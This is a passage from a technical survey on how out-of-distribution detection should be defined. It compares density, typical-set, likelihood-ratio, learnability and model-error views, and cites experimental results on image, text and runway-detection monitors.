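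A finite sample doesn't reveal the support either. A natural estimate is the convex hull of the training images, the set of all their weighted averages. *Learning in High Dimension Always Amounts to Extrapolation* (Balestriero, Pesenti and LeCun, 2021) shows that new samples almost never fall inside this hull when the inputs have many dimensions. According to a theorem the paper cites, if points are drawn uniformly from a ball in d dimensions and d is large, a new point is likely to fall inside the hull only when the sample has at least about 2^(d/2)/d points. For d = 100, that is about 11 trillion.

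Real images behave similarly. Balestriero and colleagues randomly selected from the 512 features that a pretrained network computes for each CIFAR image. With 10 features, 92% of test images fell inside the convex hull of the training images, but only 21% did with 20 features, and none did with 30. Yousefzadeh (2021), in *Deep Learning Generalization and the Convex Hull of Training Sets*, found that every CIFAR-10 and MNIST test image was outside the hull in pixel space. The distances were moderate. The farthest CIFAR-10 test image was about 3,500 units from the hull, while two training images were 4,838 units apart on average.

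The test images may still be inside the support of P. Suppose P produces points on the edge of a circle. Each new point falls outside the hull of the earlier ones, even though it came from P. The hull soon contains the centre of the circle, which P can never produce. For an image dataset, the equivalent of the centre might be a double exposure of a cat and a ship. *Out-of-Distribution Generalization via Risk Extrapolation (REx)* (2020) similarly points out that most of the volume of a high-dimensional shape lies near its boundary, so even fresh draws from P require extrapolation.

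The result does rule out a detector that accepts only images inside the hull, because it would reject every CIFAR-10 test image. Yousefzadeh also distinguishes this kind of moderate extrapolation from asking a shoe classifier to find tumours in liver scans, and connects only the second with OOD detection.

### Outside the typical set

In a normal distribution with 3,072 independent dimensions, each with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, the density is highest at the origin, but nearly all draws land about 55 units away, so a draw near the origin is extremely unlikely. This suggests that a detector should flag unusually high densities as well as unusually low ones.

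The typical set makes this precise. For a sequence of n independent draws from P, it contains the sequences that satisfy

|−(1/n) Σ log p(xᵢ) − H(P)| ≤ ε.

Samples count as in-distribution if their average log density is within ε of the value expected for P. For a single image, the detector compares the image's log density with the average for the training set. House numbers and plain grey squares would then count as abnormal because their densities are too high.

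Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath object that this explanation requires images of house numbers to be in the support of CIFAR-10, and that no test can separate two distributions perfectly if their supports overlap. This is true, but the overlap could be so small that a test would almost never make an error.

They also show that a worse model of P can give better detection. In one experiment, they treated a trained Glow model as the true P and used photos of celebrities as Q. Scoring by the true density gave an AUROC of 96%. A second Glow, trained only briefly on 40,000 samples from the first, gave 98%. This result is easier to explain if detection depends on how Q differs from P as well as on knowing P.

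Their best objection is that the choice of set is arbitrary. If a coin that lands heads 75% of the time is tossed 100 times, the typical set consists of sequences with close to 75 heads. All heads is outside it, yet that sequence is about 850 billion times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads and 25 tails. Replacing one such sequence in the set with all heads gives a set of the same size with a higher total probability, but now all heads is normal and the removed sequence is OOD. If the aim is a small set that contains nearly all the probability, the new set is slightly better.

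Most people would still find 100 heads more suspicious than a jumbled sequence, probably because they can think of another explanation for the heads, such as a two-headed coin, but no equally simple one for the jumble. They are comparing P with a second distribution, whereas the typical set is defined using P alone. The typical set also depends on the choice of coordinates, as density does. Le Lan and Dinh note that every point is typical in coordinates where P is uniform.

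### Why P alone cannot be enough

A short argument shows that no rule can catch every distribution other than P.

1. A detector accepts some region A of the possible inputs and flags the rest. Suppose it flags 5% of the draws from P, so that P gives A a probability of 95%.
2. Let Q be P restricted to A. To draw from Q, draw from P and try again whenever the result falls outside A.
3. Q differs from P, because it gives A a probability of 100%.
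4. Every draw from Q falls in A, so the detector never flags one.

The argument holds for any false alarm rate strictly between 0% and 100%, and for any way of choosing A. A detector that never flags a draw from P also misses any Q that produces the same outcomes as P in different proportions, as the loaded die did compared with the fair one.

This Q is the training distribution without its most unusual 5%. It meets the literal definition of an out-distribution, but hardly anyone would mind failing to detect it. To exclude it, the definition must also specify which differences matter.

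Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath prove a stronger result that covers all thresholds at once. Let φ be any single number computed from an input, possibly with full knowledge of P. Suppose that, for a set of values of φ with positive probability under P, the distribution of inputs given φ is not concentrated on a single input. Then there are distributions Q ≠ P for which every test based on φ has a detection rate equal to its false alarm rate, which is no better than guessing. *Beyond Binary Out-of-Distribution Detection* builds on this result.

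The researchers illustrate the theorem with a normal distribution on a plane, where the density depends only on a point's distance from the centre. They move each point around the centre, keeping its distance the same, until it reaches a fixed diagonal line. The new distribution lies entirely on that line, but each point's density under P is unchanged, so a test based on density can't distinguish the new distribution from the original.

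Collecting unlabelled inputs after deployment does not remove the ambiguity. *Self-Poisoning in Adaptive Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) describes two situations that produce identical data. Suppose a detector's threshold flags the 5% of P's draws with the highest scores, and later 14.5% of inputs exceed it. P may have drifted, making once-rare inputs more common, or 10% of the inputs may come from elsewhere and score just like that top 5%. The threshold should rise in the first case and stay the same in the second, but no procedure that uses only the unlabelled data can distinguish them.

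### Naming a second distribution

If someone specifies Q, the best possible test flags the inputs with the highest likelihood ratio, q(x)/p(x). The Neyman–Pearson lemma, from 1933, states that this test catches the most draws from Q among all tests with the same false alarm rate. Zhang and Wischik point out that scoring by this ratio also gives the highest possible AUROC.

In their example, with a standard deviation of 0.1 for Q, the ratio is 10·exp(−49.5x²), which is highest at zero. It exceeds 1 between about −0.22 and 0.22. Flagging inputs in that range catches 97% of Q's draws and raises false alarms on 17% of P's. The AUROC is 94%, because the ratio ranks inputs in exactly the reverse order of density, which gave 6%. Changing coordinates doesn't change the ratio, because it multiplies p and q by the same factor at each point.

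Bishop observed that the low-density rule is the likelihood ratio test that results when q, the density of out-of-distribution inputs, is constant. For images, a constant q makes every combination of pixel values equally likely, and nearly all such combinations look like television static. A density threshold is therefore the best possible detector of static, but that is no reason to expect it to detect images of house numbers. The constant q also explains why the rule depends on the choice of coordinates, since a distribution that is uniform in x is not uniform in x².

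Zhang and Wischik show that many proposed repairs to density scoring amount to different choices of q. One method fits q to training images that have been perturbed to remove the content but keep the background, or at least are meant to be. Another sets q(x) proportional to 2^(−L(x)), where L(x) is the number of bits in the compressed image, so simple images get a high q. Others fit q to a large general collection of images.

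They regard the ratio as the principled method rather than a workaround. They also suggest defining the semantics of P as whatever features are absent from q, which would make the semantics depend on the comparison with q instead of on labels.

This approach requires the user to choose q before the unfamiliar inputs arrive, and a poor choice can make detection fail. In *Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection on Deep Probabilistic Generative Models*, Choi, Yoon and colleagues (2021) found that methods that train a network on perturbed images as stand-ins for OOD data fail on some other OOD datasets. Zhang and Wischik leave open which choices of q generalize to other kinds of OOD input.

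### Conditions that make detection learnable

Most users cannot specify Q exactly. In *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2022) study the case where users specify only a family of possible pairs (P, Q). The algorithm sees examples from P and none from Q. Detection is learnable if, as the sample grows, a single algorithm's error approaches the lowest error its set of classifiers allows, at a rate that holds for every pair in the family.

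Detection is not learnable over all pairs of in-distribution and out-of-distribution distributions, unless the set of classifiers is trivial. Requiring the two distributions in each pair to have disjoint supports is not enough to make it learnable. Fang and colleagues prove that, under this requirement, some architecture makes detection learnable if and only if the number of possible inputs is finite. Their result covers fully connected networks and detectors that threshold a softmax score.

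Digital images technically meet that condition, since the number of possible images of CIFAR-10's size is finite (256³⁰⁷²). But one way to succeed in a finite space is to accept only inputs that have already appeared, which works once the sample covers nearly all of P. No image dataset comes close to that coverage, so learnability in this sense guarantees very little in practice.

Fang and colleagues also consider families with finitely many versions of P. If the inputs are bounded, detection is then learnable exactly when, for each P, a single classifier can perform close to the best possible on P and on every Q paired with it. Including all the restricted versions of P from the argument above would normally violate this condition, because a classifier that accepts P's inputs also accepts theirs.

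Garov and Chaudhuri (2025), in *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, distinguish two kinds of guarantee. Uniform learnability means that one sample size, fixed in advance, works for every pair in the family, while non-uniform learnability allows the sample size to depend on the pair. The table gives their results for inputs that are lists of real numbers.

| Assumption | Non-uniform | Uniform |
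|---|---|---|
| Disjoint supports | No | No |
| Supports more than a known distance τ apart | Yes | Only with a further condition, such as a known limit on the width of P's support |
| Disjoint supports, and P or Q has a density of known smoothness | Yes | Only with a further condition, such as a known limit on the width of P's support |
| Disjoint supports, and P's support is convex | No, in two or more dimensions | No, in two or more dimensions |
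| As above, and P has a density | Yes | No, in two or more dimensions |

Disjoint supports are not enough to make OOD detection learnable. Suppose in-distribution inputs can be any number from 0 to 1 except one secret number, and every OOD input is that number. A learner cannot identify the secret number from any sample of permitted ones. Garov and Chaudhuri use a set of rules of this form to disprove a conjecture by Fang and colleagues that detection is learnable whenever a set of classifiers simple enough for ordinary supervised learning contains a perfect one.

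With a minimum distance, the detector can accept everything within τ of a training example. No OOD input is that close, so the only errors are false alarms, which become rarer as examples accumulate. When P has a density and a convex support, the detector can accept the convex hull of the sample for the same reason. The guarantee is sound, but false alarms can remain common even with many examples. In the CIFAR-10 results, the hull of 50,000 training images contained none of the test images.

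Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues study a closely related problem, learning a category from positive examples alone, in *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (2026). They place no restriction on how the inputs are distributed, but assume the true category belongs to a known class of regions. If the regions are upright rectangles, the learner can accept the smallest rectangle that contains the sample, because this rectangle always lies inside the true one.

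A learner can easily learn a region on one side of a straight line from examples of both sides, but not from examples of one side alone, because many different lines leave the whole sample on the same side, and the area common to all those regions can be a polygon with any number of edges. The general criterion is that the finite intersections of the regions must have a finite VC dimension, meaning that there is a limit to how many points they can divide in every possible way. Ben-David and colleagues prove that if the learner's answer must belong to the original class, a further condition is necessary, which limits how often the candidate regions include points the sample leaves in doubt.

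Anyone who defines OOD as improbable under P must therefore also specify a particular Q, a family of possible Qs, or a class of shapes for the accepted region. Even the minimum distance condition, which sounds neutral, requires a way to measure distance. Yousefzadeh points out that changing a cat's colour or background moves the image a long way in pixel space. A user who wants the detector to accept that cat must measure distance by other features, and choosing them means deciding which differences matter.

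## The view that what matters is whether the model is wrong

Every definition so far starts from the training data and needs someone to decide what else belongs with them. In *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*, Guérin, Delmas and colleagues start from the trained model. They study runtime monitors, programs that run alongside a neural network and reject predictions that would be unsafe to act on. Someone who lands a drone by camera cares mainly whether the network's prediction about the image is correct, and the image's source is at most a clue to that. This concern is close to Amodei and colleagues' aim that a system should detect when it is performing badly. Guérin and colleagues regard OOD detection as a proxy for that aim, based on the belief that a network's knowledge is the same as the contents of its training data.

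Let X be the set of possible inputs, Ω(x) the correct answer for an input x, and f(x) the model's answer. The model scope is

D_f = {x ∈ X : f(x) = Ω(x)}.

A perfect monitor accepts every input in D_f and rejects the rest. A perfect OOD detector does the same with D_ID, the set of all inputs drawn from the same distribution as the training data. The model and the correct answers completely determine D_f, whereas D_ID is only as well defined as that distribution, P. Two networks trained on the same images share D_ID but usually have different D_f.

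Guérin and colleagues brightened CIFAR-10's test images to show how vague D_ID is. Their ResNet-34 had an accuracy of 0.937 on the originals, 0.804 at a brightness factor of 2, 0.552 at 3 and 0.379 at 4. These accuracies don't mark a point where the images become OOD. The model scope needs no such cut-off because it sorts each image by whether the network labels it correctly. One photo of a cat stays in scope at all four brightness levels, while a photo of a frog is out of scope even at its original brightness.

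Another option is to call a group of images OOD when the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen level. With a level of 75%, the images at factors of 3 and 4 would be OOD. Guérin and colleagues find this clearer than the usual definition, but it can't be applied to a single photo.

The scope is precisely defined only where the correct answer is precisely defined. Guérin and colleagues themselves ask whether a dog that has almost vanished into white is still a dog. Labelling a lynx "cat" is an error only if the class excludes wild cats. Tasks other than classification also require a decision about how close an output must be to count as correct. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) study a network that draws a box around the runway in a landing image. They require the overlap between this box and the true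 one to be at least 70% of the area the two cover together. The more common 50% threshold would put more images in scope for the same network. So although the scope view does not use P, it still needs a full specification of the task.

### Where a perfect OOD detector goes wrong

The scope and the in-distribution set can differ because a model may be right about some shifted inputs and wrong about some ordinary ones. Suppose a classifier misclassifies 50 of 900 ordinary inputs and 20 of 100 shifted inputs, such as blurred photos of known classes.

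| | Inputs rejected | Errors caught | Correct answers discarded | Errors among accepted inputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perfect OOD detector | 100 | 20 of 70 | 80 | 50 of 900 |
| Perfect scope monitor | 70 | 70 of 70 | 0 | 0 of 930 |

The OOD detector separates shifted inputs from ordinary ones without a mistake, yet it misses 50 of the model's 70 errors, and four in five of the inputs it rejects would have been classified correctly. The error rate among accepted inputs falls only from 7% to 5.6%. Shift is still a useful proxy for error, since a shifted input here is 3.6 times as likely to be misclassified as an ordinary one, but detecting shift perfectly is much less effective at catching errors than it sounds.

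New classes are a special case. If the 100 unusual inputs belonged to classes outside the classifier's list, all 100 answers would be wrong, so rejecting them would discard no correct ones. The detector would still accept the 50 ordinary inputs that the classifier gets wrong.

Guérin and colleagues measured both effects on real images. They used CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and a dataset of house numbers as in-distribution data, and paired each with nine OOD sets. Three contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated test images, and three contained adversarial examples. Testing each pairing with two architectures, DenseNet and ResNet, gave 54 scenarios. They simulated a perfect OOD detector by using the known source of each image, and checked how many of the network's errors it caught.

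Even with new classes, where being out-of-distribution should be the best proxy for being wrong, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of the network's errors. It caught a smaller share with altered images and adversarial examples, and there it also rejected many images that the network had labelled correctly.

The 93% depends on how common new classes are in the test. Take a classifier that gets 630 of 10,000 ordinary images wrong, as the ResNet-34 did at normal brightness. If the test adds 10,000 images of new classes, a perfect OOD detector catches 10,000 of 10,630 errors, or 94%. If it adds only 100, the detector catches 100 of 730, or 14%. In a deployment where new classes are rare, most errors would be on ordinary images, and the case against the proxy would be much stronger than the experiment suggests.

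The researchers also tested whether OOD results identify the best monitor for catching errors. They compared six monitors: the MSP, the energy score (the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the logits), versions of both with ReAct, the Mahalanobis detector, and Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training images' internal features and rejects anything outside them. They ran a statistical test on each pair of monitors across the 54 scenarios, once for detecting OOD images and once for detecting errors.

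Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors, but not the largest share of OOD images. The benefit of adding ReAct was also easier to see when the monitors were judged on catching errors. The comparisons give the five score-based monitors some advantage, because the researchers set each threshold at the value that best balanced missed cases against false alarms, and nobody could know that value in deployment.

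Targeting the model's errors also changes how to build a monitor. The ResNet-34 misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images, and a monitor that treats these as examples of safe inputs will accept too much. Leaving such images out when building the Outside-the-Box monitor raised the average share of errors it caught from 75% to 77%, with almost no change in precision.

### Comparing monitors when the scope moves

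Averly and Chao (2023) reach much the same position in *Unified Out-Of-Distribution Detection*. They propose rejecting whatever the deployed classifier gets wrong, whether the cause is a new class, a change of style or an ordinary mistake. They found that no detector was best for all three, and that the MSP often beat newer methods on misclassified images of known classes. They also suggest setting the threshold to accept 95% of correctly classified images, rather than the usual 95% of all in-distribution images. Misclassified images tend to have low scores, so this threshold is stricter and rejects more images of new classes.

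Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022), in *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, point out that many OOD papers say they aim to detect classifier failures, then test something else. But they also find a difficulty with using errors as the target, because some methods change how the classifier trains. This changes which inputs it gets wrong, and therefore the test.

Suppose classifier A makes 50 errors on 1,000 images and its monitor catches 20 of them. Classifier B makes the same 50 errors plus another 50 that are easy to spot, and its monitor catches 70 of the 100. B's monitor has the better detection rate, 70% against 40%, even though both monitors miss 30 errors and B is the less accurate classifier.

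Jaeger and colleagues therefore recommend a measure that covers the classifier and the monitor together. The inputs are ranked by the model's confidence, highest first, and the measure is the average of the error rates among the inputs accepted at each threshold. If the model misclassifies only the third of four inputs, the rates are 0, 0, 1/3 and 1/4, for an average of 14.6%. A lower average is better, and a classifier can lower it by making fewer errors.

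The measure reversed one published result. ConfidNet, which trains an extra network to estimate the classifier's confidence, had looked better than averaging softmax outputs over many runs with parts of the network randomly switched off. But the averaging also made the classifier more accurate, and on CIFAR-100 its combined score was 6.7%, against 7.27% for ConfidNet (lower is better).

The table compares the MSP with the Mahalanobis detector on a Vision Transformer trained on CIFAR-100. It gives average error rates from 2022, and the rates for new classes exclude ordinary images that the classifier got wrong.

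| Test images | MSP | Mahalanobis |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.4% | 2.1% |
| New sub-classes of known categories | 7.0% | 15.8% |
| Corrupted | 6.9% | 8.3% |
| New classes from CIFAR-10 | 23.8% | 21.9% |
| New classes from TinyImageNet | 25.5% | 22.2% |
| House numbers | 45.6% | 47.0% |

The Mahalanobis detector was better for two of the three sources of new classes and worse for everything else. Across all their datasets, Jaeger and colleagues found no published method that beat simple softmax confidence (MSP) over a realistic range of failures. Rounding may have hidden this from earlier researchers. At the usual 32-bit precision, many of a strong network's confidences round to exactly 1, so they can no longer be ranked. On CIFAR-10, rounding alone cut the MSP's AUROC for detecting errors from 94.9% to 85.9%.

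### Errors that matter to a whole system

A robot has many components besides its classifier, and some classification errors do no harm. *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (Sinha, Sharma and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a delivery drone. If the drone's vision network misses a distant bird of an unfamiliar species, probably nothing happens, but if it misses a nearby tree, the drone may crash. Both objects may be absent from the training data, so neither the scope nor P distinguishes the harmless error from the dangerous one.

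Sinha and colleagues separate two ideas that people call OOD. One is a change in distribution, which is useful for predicting average performance across many inputs. The other is being outside a model's "domain of competence", the conditions in which people can trust its individual predictions. Competence requires a measure of performance, which they suggest could be the success of the whole system, such as how well a drone lands.

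On this view, whether an input is dangerous depends on the circumstances. A single missed obstacle may be harmless at low speed but fatal at high speed. Several misses in a row matter more than the same number spread over a flight, and misses are likely to cluster because a drone flying at night captures one dark image after another. A second sensor may make a camera error irrelevant. A monitor therefore needs data on the drone's state and from its other sensors, as well as the image.

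A robot in the air must also decide what to do after rejecting a prediction. Landing is a sensible response to a failing camera unless there's a busy road below. Sinha and colleagues set out these problems as a research agenda and offer no experiments, but their argument shows that "the model is wrong" can itself be a proxy for "the system will fail".

### Correctness at run time, and correctness by luck

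A monitor can't check whether f(x) equals Ω(x) while the model is running, because if Ω(x) were available, nobody would need the model. Dario and colleagues, who include three of the four people who wrote the 2022 paper, call the definition of model scope "purely theoretical" for this reason. Guérin and colleagues had already answered part of this objection by presenting the scope as a standard for evaluating monitors. Researchers have labelled test images, so they can count a monitor's hits and misses afterwards. *Can we Defend Against the Unknown?* (2024), a study of how to set monitors' thresholds, adopts the same standard because the standard doesn't require a definition of OOD.

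But testing a monitor still requires choosing a distribution, because someone has to pick the test images. A given model's scope is fixed, while the share of the model's errors that a monitor catches depends on which inputs it receives and how often, as the change from 94% to 14% showed. Guérin and colleagues recommend including OOD images in these tests, which they say researchers who study error detection rarely do.

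Dario and colleagues' own experiment, which compared two monitors for the runway network, shows why this matters. One monitor checks only the image and rejects it if its brightness, saturation, entropy or amount of edge is extreme compared with the training set. The other checks values inside the network and rejects patterns unlike those that accompanied correct detections. The table gives percentages of all test images.

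| Test images | Network wrong | Image monitor: errors caught | Image monitor: correct answers discarded | Internal monitor: errors caught | Internal monitor: correct answers discarded |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 20.2% | 4.1% | 15.0% | 4.0% | 6.6% |
| Medium fog | 26.1% | 19.9% | 58.7% | 5.7% | 8.6% |
| Strongest noise | 81.6% | 81.6% | 18.4% | 4.7% | 8.5% |

On ordinary images, the internal monitor caught about as many errors as the image monitor at less than half the cost. On very noisy images, it missed nearly all of them, while the image monitor caught every error by rejecting every image. Dario and colleagues conclude that the two are complementary. The results show that a monitor built to find a model's errors can be worse at finding them than a crude check for unusual images, perhaps because noise that confuses the network also corrupts the values the monitor reads. This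 isn't an argument against judging monitors by errors, since the table counts errors.

Another objection is that a model can be right without good reason. If a cat-and-dog classifier guesses at random on severely damaged photos, about half of them count as in scope because the guesses are correct. Two equally damaged photos can therefore differ in whether they are in scope, even though nobody should rely on either answer. The survey by Yang and colleagues allows for this by counting inputs to which a model is not meant to generalise as out-of-distribution, whatever the model answers.

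Valentin, Bruvik and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System*, redefine "scope" so that an input is in scope if the network has found the features its answer ought to rest on. They trained a Vision Transformer to locate runway corners and broke its internal activity into 512 recurring patterns. Patterns that appeared about equally often in images from two simulators and two satellite services, such as runway edges and threshold markings, counted as content. Those that appeared more often in some sources than in others counted as style. About 82% of the weight behind the network's answers came from content.

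Their detector needs only 34 of the 512 patterns. It separated images that contained the runway from crops that left out all four corners with an AUROC of 96%. That is good evidence that the network registers whether a runway is there, but it doesn't test whether a correct answer was lucky, because no answer to the cropped images could be correct. The detector had also been trained on crops of the same kind. The new definition is less exact than the old one, since the researchers split content from style at the median, which makes half of the patterns content by construction.

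### Detectors that answer a different question

In *Position: Supervised Classifiers Answer the Wrong Questions for OOD Detection*, Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) agree that standard detectors don't measure what they should, but they keep the original aim of detecting whether an input comes from a different distribution. They criticise logit-based detectors such as the MSP, which measure only uncertainty about which known label applies, and feature-based detectors such as Mahalanobis, because an OOD input can have features close to those of the training images.

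The extended version, *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*, demonstrates this with a ResNet-18 trained to separate CIFAR-10's airplanes, cats and trucks, which it did with 95% accuracy. Li and colleagues then tested it on images of dogs. The model had not been trained to tell dogs from cats, and its features for the two overlapped almost entirely. The Mahalanobis detector's AUROC was 53.7%, barely better than guessing.

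For larger networks trained on ImageNet, they estimated the best score any feature-based detector could reach. They trained a linear classifier on the features of in-distribution images and of OOD images, which a real detector would not have in training, and treated its remaining error as irreducible. Even with features from the largest network, which was trained on internet-scale data, the error on ImageNet-OOD was more than 5%. This limit is only rough, because a nonlinear classifier might separate the features better, and because this classifier, like the linear probe on SSB-hard, had trained on images from the OOD set.

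The network may also contain the right information mixed with much that is irrelevant. When Li and colleagues kept only the directions in feature space that best separated a particular OOD set, the Mahalanobis detector's AUROC rose by more than 10 points on average. But the directions that suited ImageNet-OOD made detection worse on textures and on photographs of plants, so choosing the right directions requires knowing Q.

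Logit-based detectors can misclassify in-distribution images as OOD and OOD images as in-distribution. Some ImageNet photos show several objects, so low confidence in any one label is reasonable, and logit-based detectors separated these photos from ImageNet-OOD with an AUROC of only about 60%. Networks also give confident answers on some OOD inputs. Across 14 networks and three OOD sets, an MSP threshold that accepted 95% of ImageNet images also accepted 66.5% of OOD images on average.

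The results were similar for text. A BART language model trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another scored 96.3% on its own test data. At the same 95% setting, logit-based detectors accepted at least 95% of sentence pairs from a dataset of image captions and 83% to 88% of pairs from a question-answering dataset.

Contamination can also produce low scores. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) reports a benchmark whose OOD set included a class from the model's training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 32.6% to 91.1%. Li and colleagues' three-class experiment does not have this flaw, and they also tested the main fixes other researchers have proposed.

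| Proposed repair | What Li and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| Combine features and logits | Helped on textures, but gave no consistent gain elsewhere |
| Train the network to be unsure about sample OOD images | Improved detection of most new classes, but cut accuracy on shifted images of known classes by more than 10% |
| Measure uncertainty about the network's own weights | Detection got worse as training data increased |
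| Add an "unseen" class | With cups and skyscrapers as examples, it caught bottles and cans but not hamsters and mice |
| Use larger networks and more data | Helped slowly, but a large gap remained |
| Model the density of the inputs | Better density models were often worse detectors |

The third result follows because this kind of uncertainty is about the model's weights. With enough data, only one setting of the weights remains plausible, so the uncertainty vanishes even though OOD inputs still exist. Li and colleagues tested this by fitting a single linear layer to fixed features, where enough data from three classes determines all the weights. A more flexible model could remain uncertain in regions without data, so the experiment doesn't rule out the whole approach.

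The last result can occur even in one dimension. Let P and Q be normal distributions with standard deviation 1 and means 0 and 2. Flagging inputs with low density under the exact P gives an AUROC of 85.5%, because it also flags large negative numbers, which nearly always come from P. A badly wrong model of P, with its mean far below zero, gives 92.1% because it ranks inputs from lowest to highest and treats the highest as the most anomalous.

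Guérin and colleagues therefore agree with Li and colleagues that a good score on the usual benchmarks is weak evidence of safety. But Guérin and colleagues would use detectors to find the model's errors instead, which most existing detectors can do without modification. Li and colleagues still want to detect inputs from another distribution, using new methods that estimate the probability that an input comes from one. The two groups would therefore judge some inputs differently.

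| Input | Different distribution? | Model wrong? |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet photo of two objects, labelled incorrectly | No | Yes |
| Caption pair that BART judges correctly | Yes | No |
| Dog that the three-class network calls a cat | Yes | Yes |

Li and colleagues would count a low MSP on the first input as a false alarm, while Guérin and colleagues would count it as a success. Accepting the second input would be a miss for Li and colleagues but the right decision for Guérin and colleagues. The two views are closer than these examples suggest, because Li and colleagues also say that many users would prefer a model that copes with mild shifts to one that flags them.

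Li and colleagues' preferred question still has the problem that led Guérin and colleagues to abandon it. The answer depends on the likelihood ratio, so someone must still specify the out-distribution. Li and colleagues accept that the definition of OOD is "ultimately user-defined". Defining the target as the model's errors avoids that choice, but it doesn't make a dog misclassified as a cat any easier to detect. If the dog's features coincide with a cat's, no score computed from those features can distinguish the two.

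## Whether a known object in new conditions should be flagged

Suppose a hospital trains a classifier to recognise pneumonia in chest X-rays from its own machine, and a second hospital uses the classifier with a newer machine. The disease is the same, but the new images have different contrast and sharpness. This is a kind of covariate shift, and whether the new images should be flagged depends on which of the three definitions one uses.

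Under the class view, a detector should accept every scan, because the new machine adds no diseases to the list. Under the density view, it should flag them all, because images like these were improbable under the training distribution P. Under the error view, it should flag only the scans the model misclassifies. If the model classifies 880 of 1,000 new scans correctly, a perfect detector accepts those 880 and flags the other 120.

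Better detection of the shift wouldn't resolve this disagreement. Anthony, Liang and colleagues (2026) note in *The Invisible Gorilla Effect in Out-of-distribution Detection* that the records stored with a medical image can reveal a new device or site. The second hospital therefore already knows its scans come from a different distribution, but it still has to decide whether to trust the model.

### Background and meaning in text

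*Types of Out-of-Distribution Texts and How to Detect Them* (Arora, Huang and He, 2021) divides the features of a text into semantic features, which help predict the label, and background features, which do not. In a film review, "beautifully" is semantic and "movie" is background. Moving from film reviews to book reviews mostly changes the background features, so the paper calls this background shift, a form of covariate shift.

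They write the features of a text x as φ_s(x) for the semantic part and φ_b(x) for the background, and assume that the two are independent and that the background is also independent of the label y. It follows that

p(y|x) ∝ p(φ_s(x)|y) p(y).

The class probabilities do not depend on the background, so a classifier that had learned them exactly would be equally confident whatever the background. Its maximum softmax probability (MSP) therefore could not reveal a background shift. The density, p(x) = p(φ_s(x)) p(φ_b(x)), falls when either the semantic features φ_s(x) or the background features φ_b(x) become unusual. Choosing between MSP and density therefore means deciding which shifts matter.

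Arora and colleagues tested this on 14 pairs of English datasets. They computed the MSP from RoBERTa, a language model they trained further as a classifier, and the density score from GPT-2, a model of similar size that predicts each word from the ones before it. The table shows some of their AUROCs from 2021. SNLI, MNLI and RTE are datasets of sentence pairs, where the task is to judge whether one sentence follows from the other.

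| Training data | OOD data | Density | MSP | Classifier's accuracy, training source → OOD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 film reviews | Yelp business reviews | 98.7% | 57.5% | 93.8% → 94.4% |
| IMDB film reviews | SST-2 film reviews | 96.9% | 82.6% | 95.5% → 89.2% |
| SNLI | RTE | 94.6% | 78.7% | 90.1% → 67.5% |
| RTE | SNLI | 81.2% | 45.1% | 75.1% → 82.0% |
| MNLI | RTE | 68.0% | 76.5% | 84.8% → 76.5% |
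| 5 news topics | 36 other news topics | 60.2% | 78.9% | No correct label |
| 4 encyclopedia categories | 10 other categories | 75.4% | 88.8% | No correct label |

Density performed better on 11 of the 12 background pairs, and the MSP performed better on both semantic pairs. Two semantic pairs are a small sample, but the result agrees with the derivation and with a simulation in which the true probabilities were known.

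The MSP's low scores look better alongside the classifier's accuracy, because the MSP detected the shift mainly where it did harm. On five of the 12 background pairs, the classifier lost more than six points of accuracy, and the MSP's AUROC was above 75% on all five. On the other seven, the classifier lost at most five points or improved, and the MSP's AUROC was never above about 67%. The density score showed no such pattern. On the Yelp reviews, the MSP failed by the standard of the density view, but the classifier was slightly more accurate on those reviews than on its own test data. A user who rejected everything the density detector flagged would have discarded thousands of correct answers.

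Arora and colleagues explain that a well-calibrated classifier is also confident when it classifies unfamiliar text correctly. They suggest that when a shift is mostly in the background, adapting the model to the new domain might be more useful than detecting the shift.

Real classifiers don't always ignore the background or use the right semantic features. Both methods generally failed on eight further pairs that used "challenge" datasets, which contain examples chosen to expose models' weaknesses. The MSP failed when misleading cues made the classifier overconfident, and the density score failed on repetitive text because repetition makes the next word easier to predict.

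### New classes photographed in the same way

Image datasets of new classes usually come from a new source too. ImageNet-OOD largely avoids this, because its photos were collected in the same way as the ImageNet-1K training photos. Yang and colleagues also looked for new classes among the neighbours of training classes in the WordNet hierarchy. The neighbours of "microwave" include ovens, coffee makers and hot plates. The photos therefore look much like the training photos, and a detector can tell them apart by little except the objects they show.

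They compared this set with ImageNet-R, which shows 200 of the training classes in forms such as paintings, cartoons, origami and toys. They used a separate network, trained without labels, to measure how far each image was from the nearest training image, then split each collection into 100 groups by distance. At similar distances, three newer detectors (the energy score, ViM and ReAct) were better at detecting a familiar class in an unfamiliar style than a new class in an ordinary photo. For the energy score, the lines fitted to the two collections started about 9.5 points of AUROC apart. The MSP showed no statistically significant difference.

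For example, all the detectors initially rated a photo of an ostrich more normal than 99% of the new-class images in ImageNet-OOD. After the researchers zoomed in on the bird, the classifier still recognised it with 98% confidence, and MSP still rated the zoomed-in photo more normal than 95% of the new-class images. For ViM and ReAct, the figure dropped to about 61%.

Some of this sensitivity does not come from training. Yang and colleagues ran the detectors on networks with random weights, which had not been trained on any images, so the AUROC should have been about 50%. It was about 50% for ImageNet-OOD, but the detectors rated blurred photos as more abnormal than ordinary ones and noisy photos as more normal. The detectors are evidently picking up differences in how even an untrained network responds to blur and noise.

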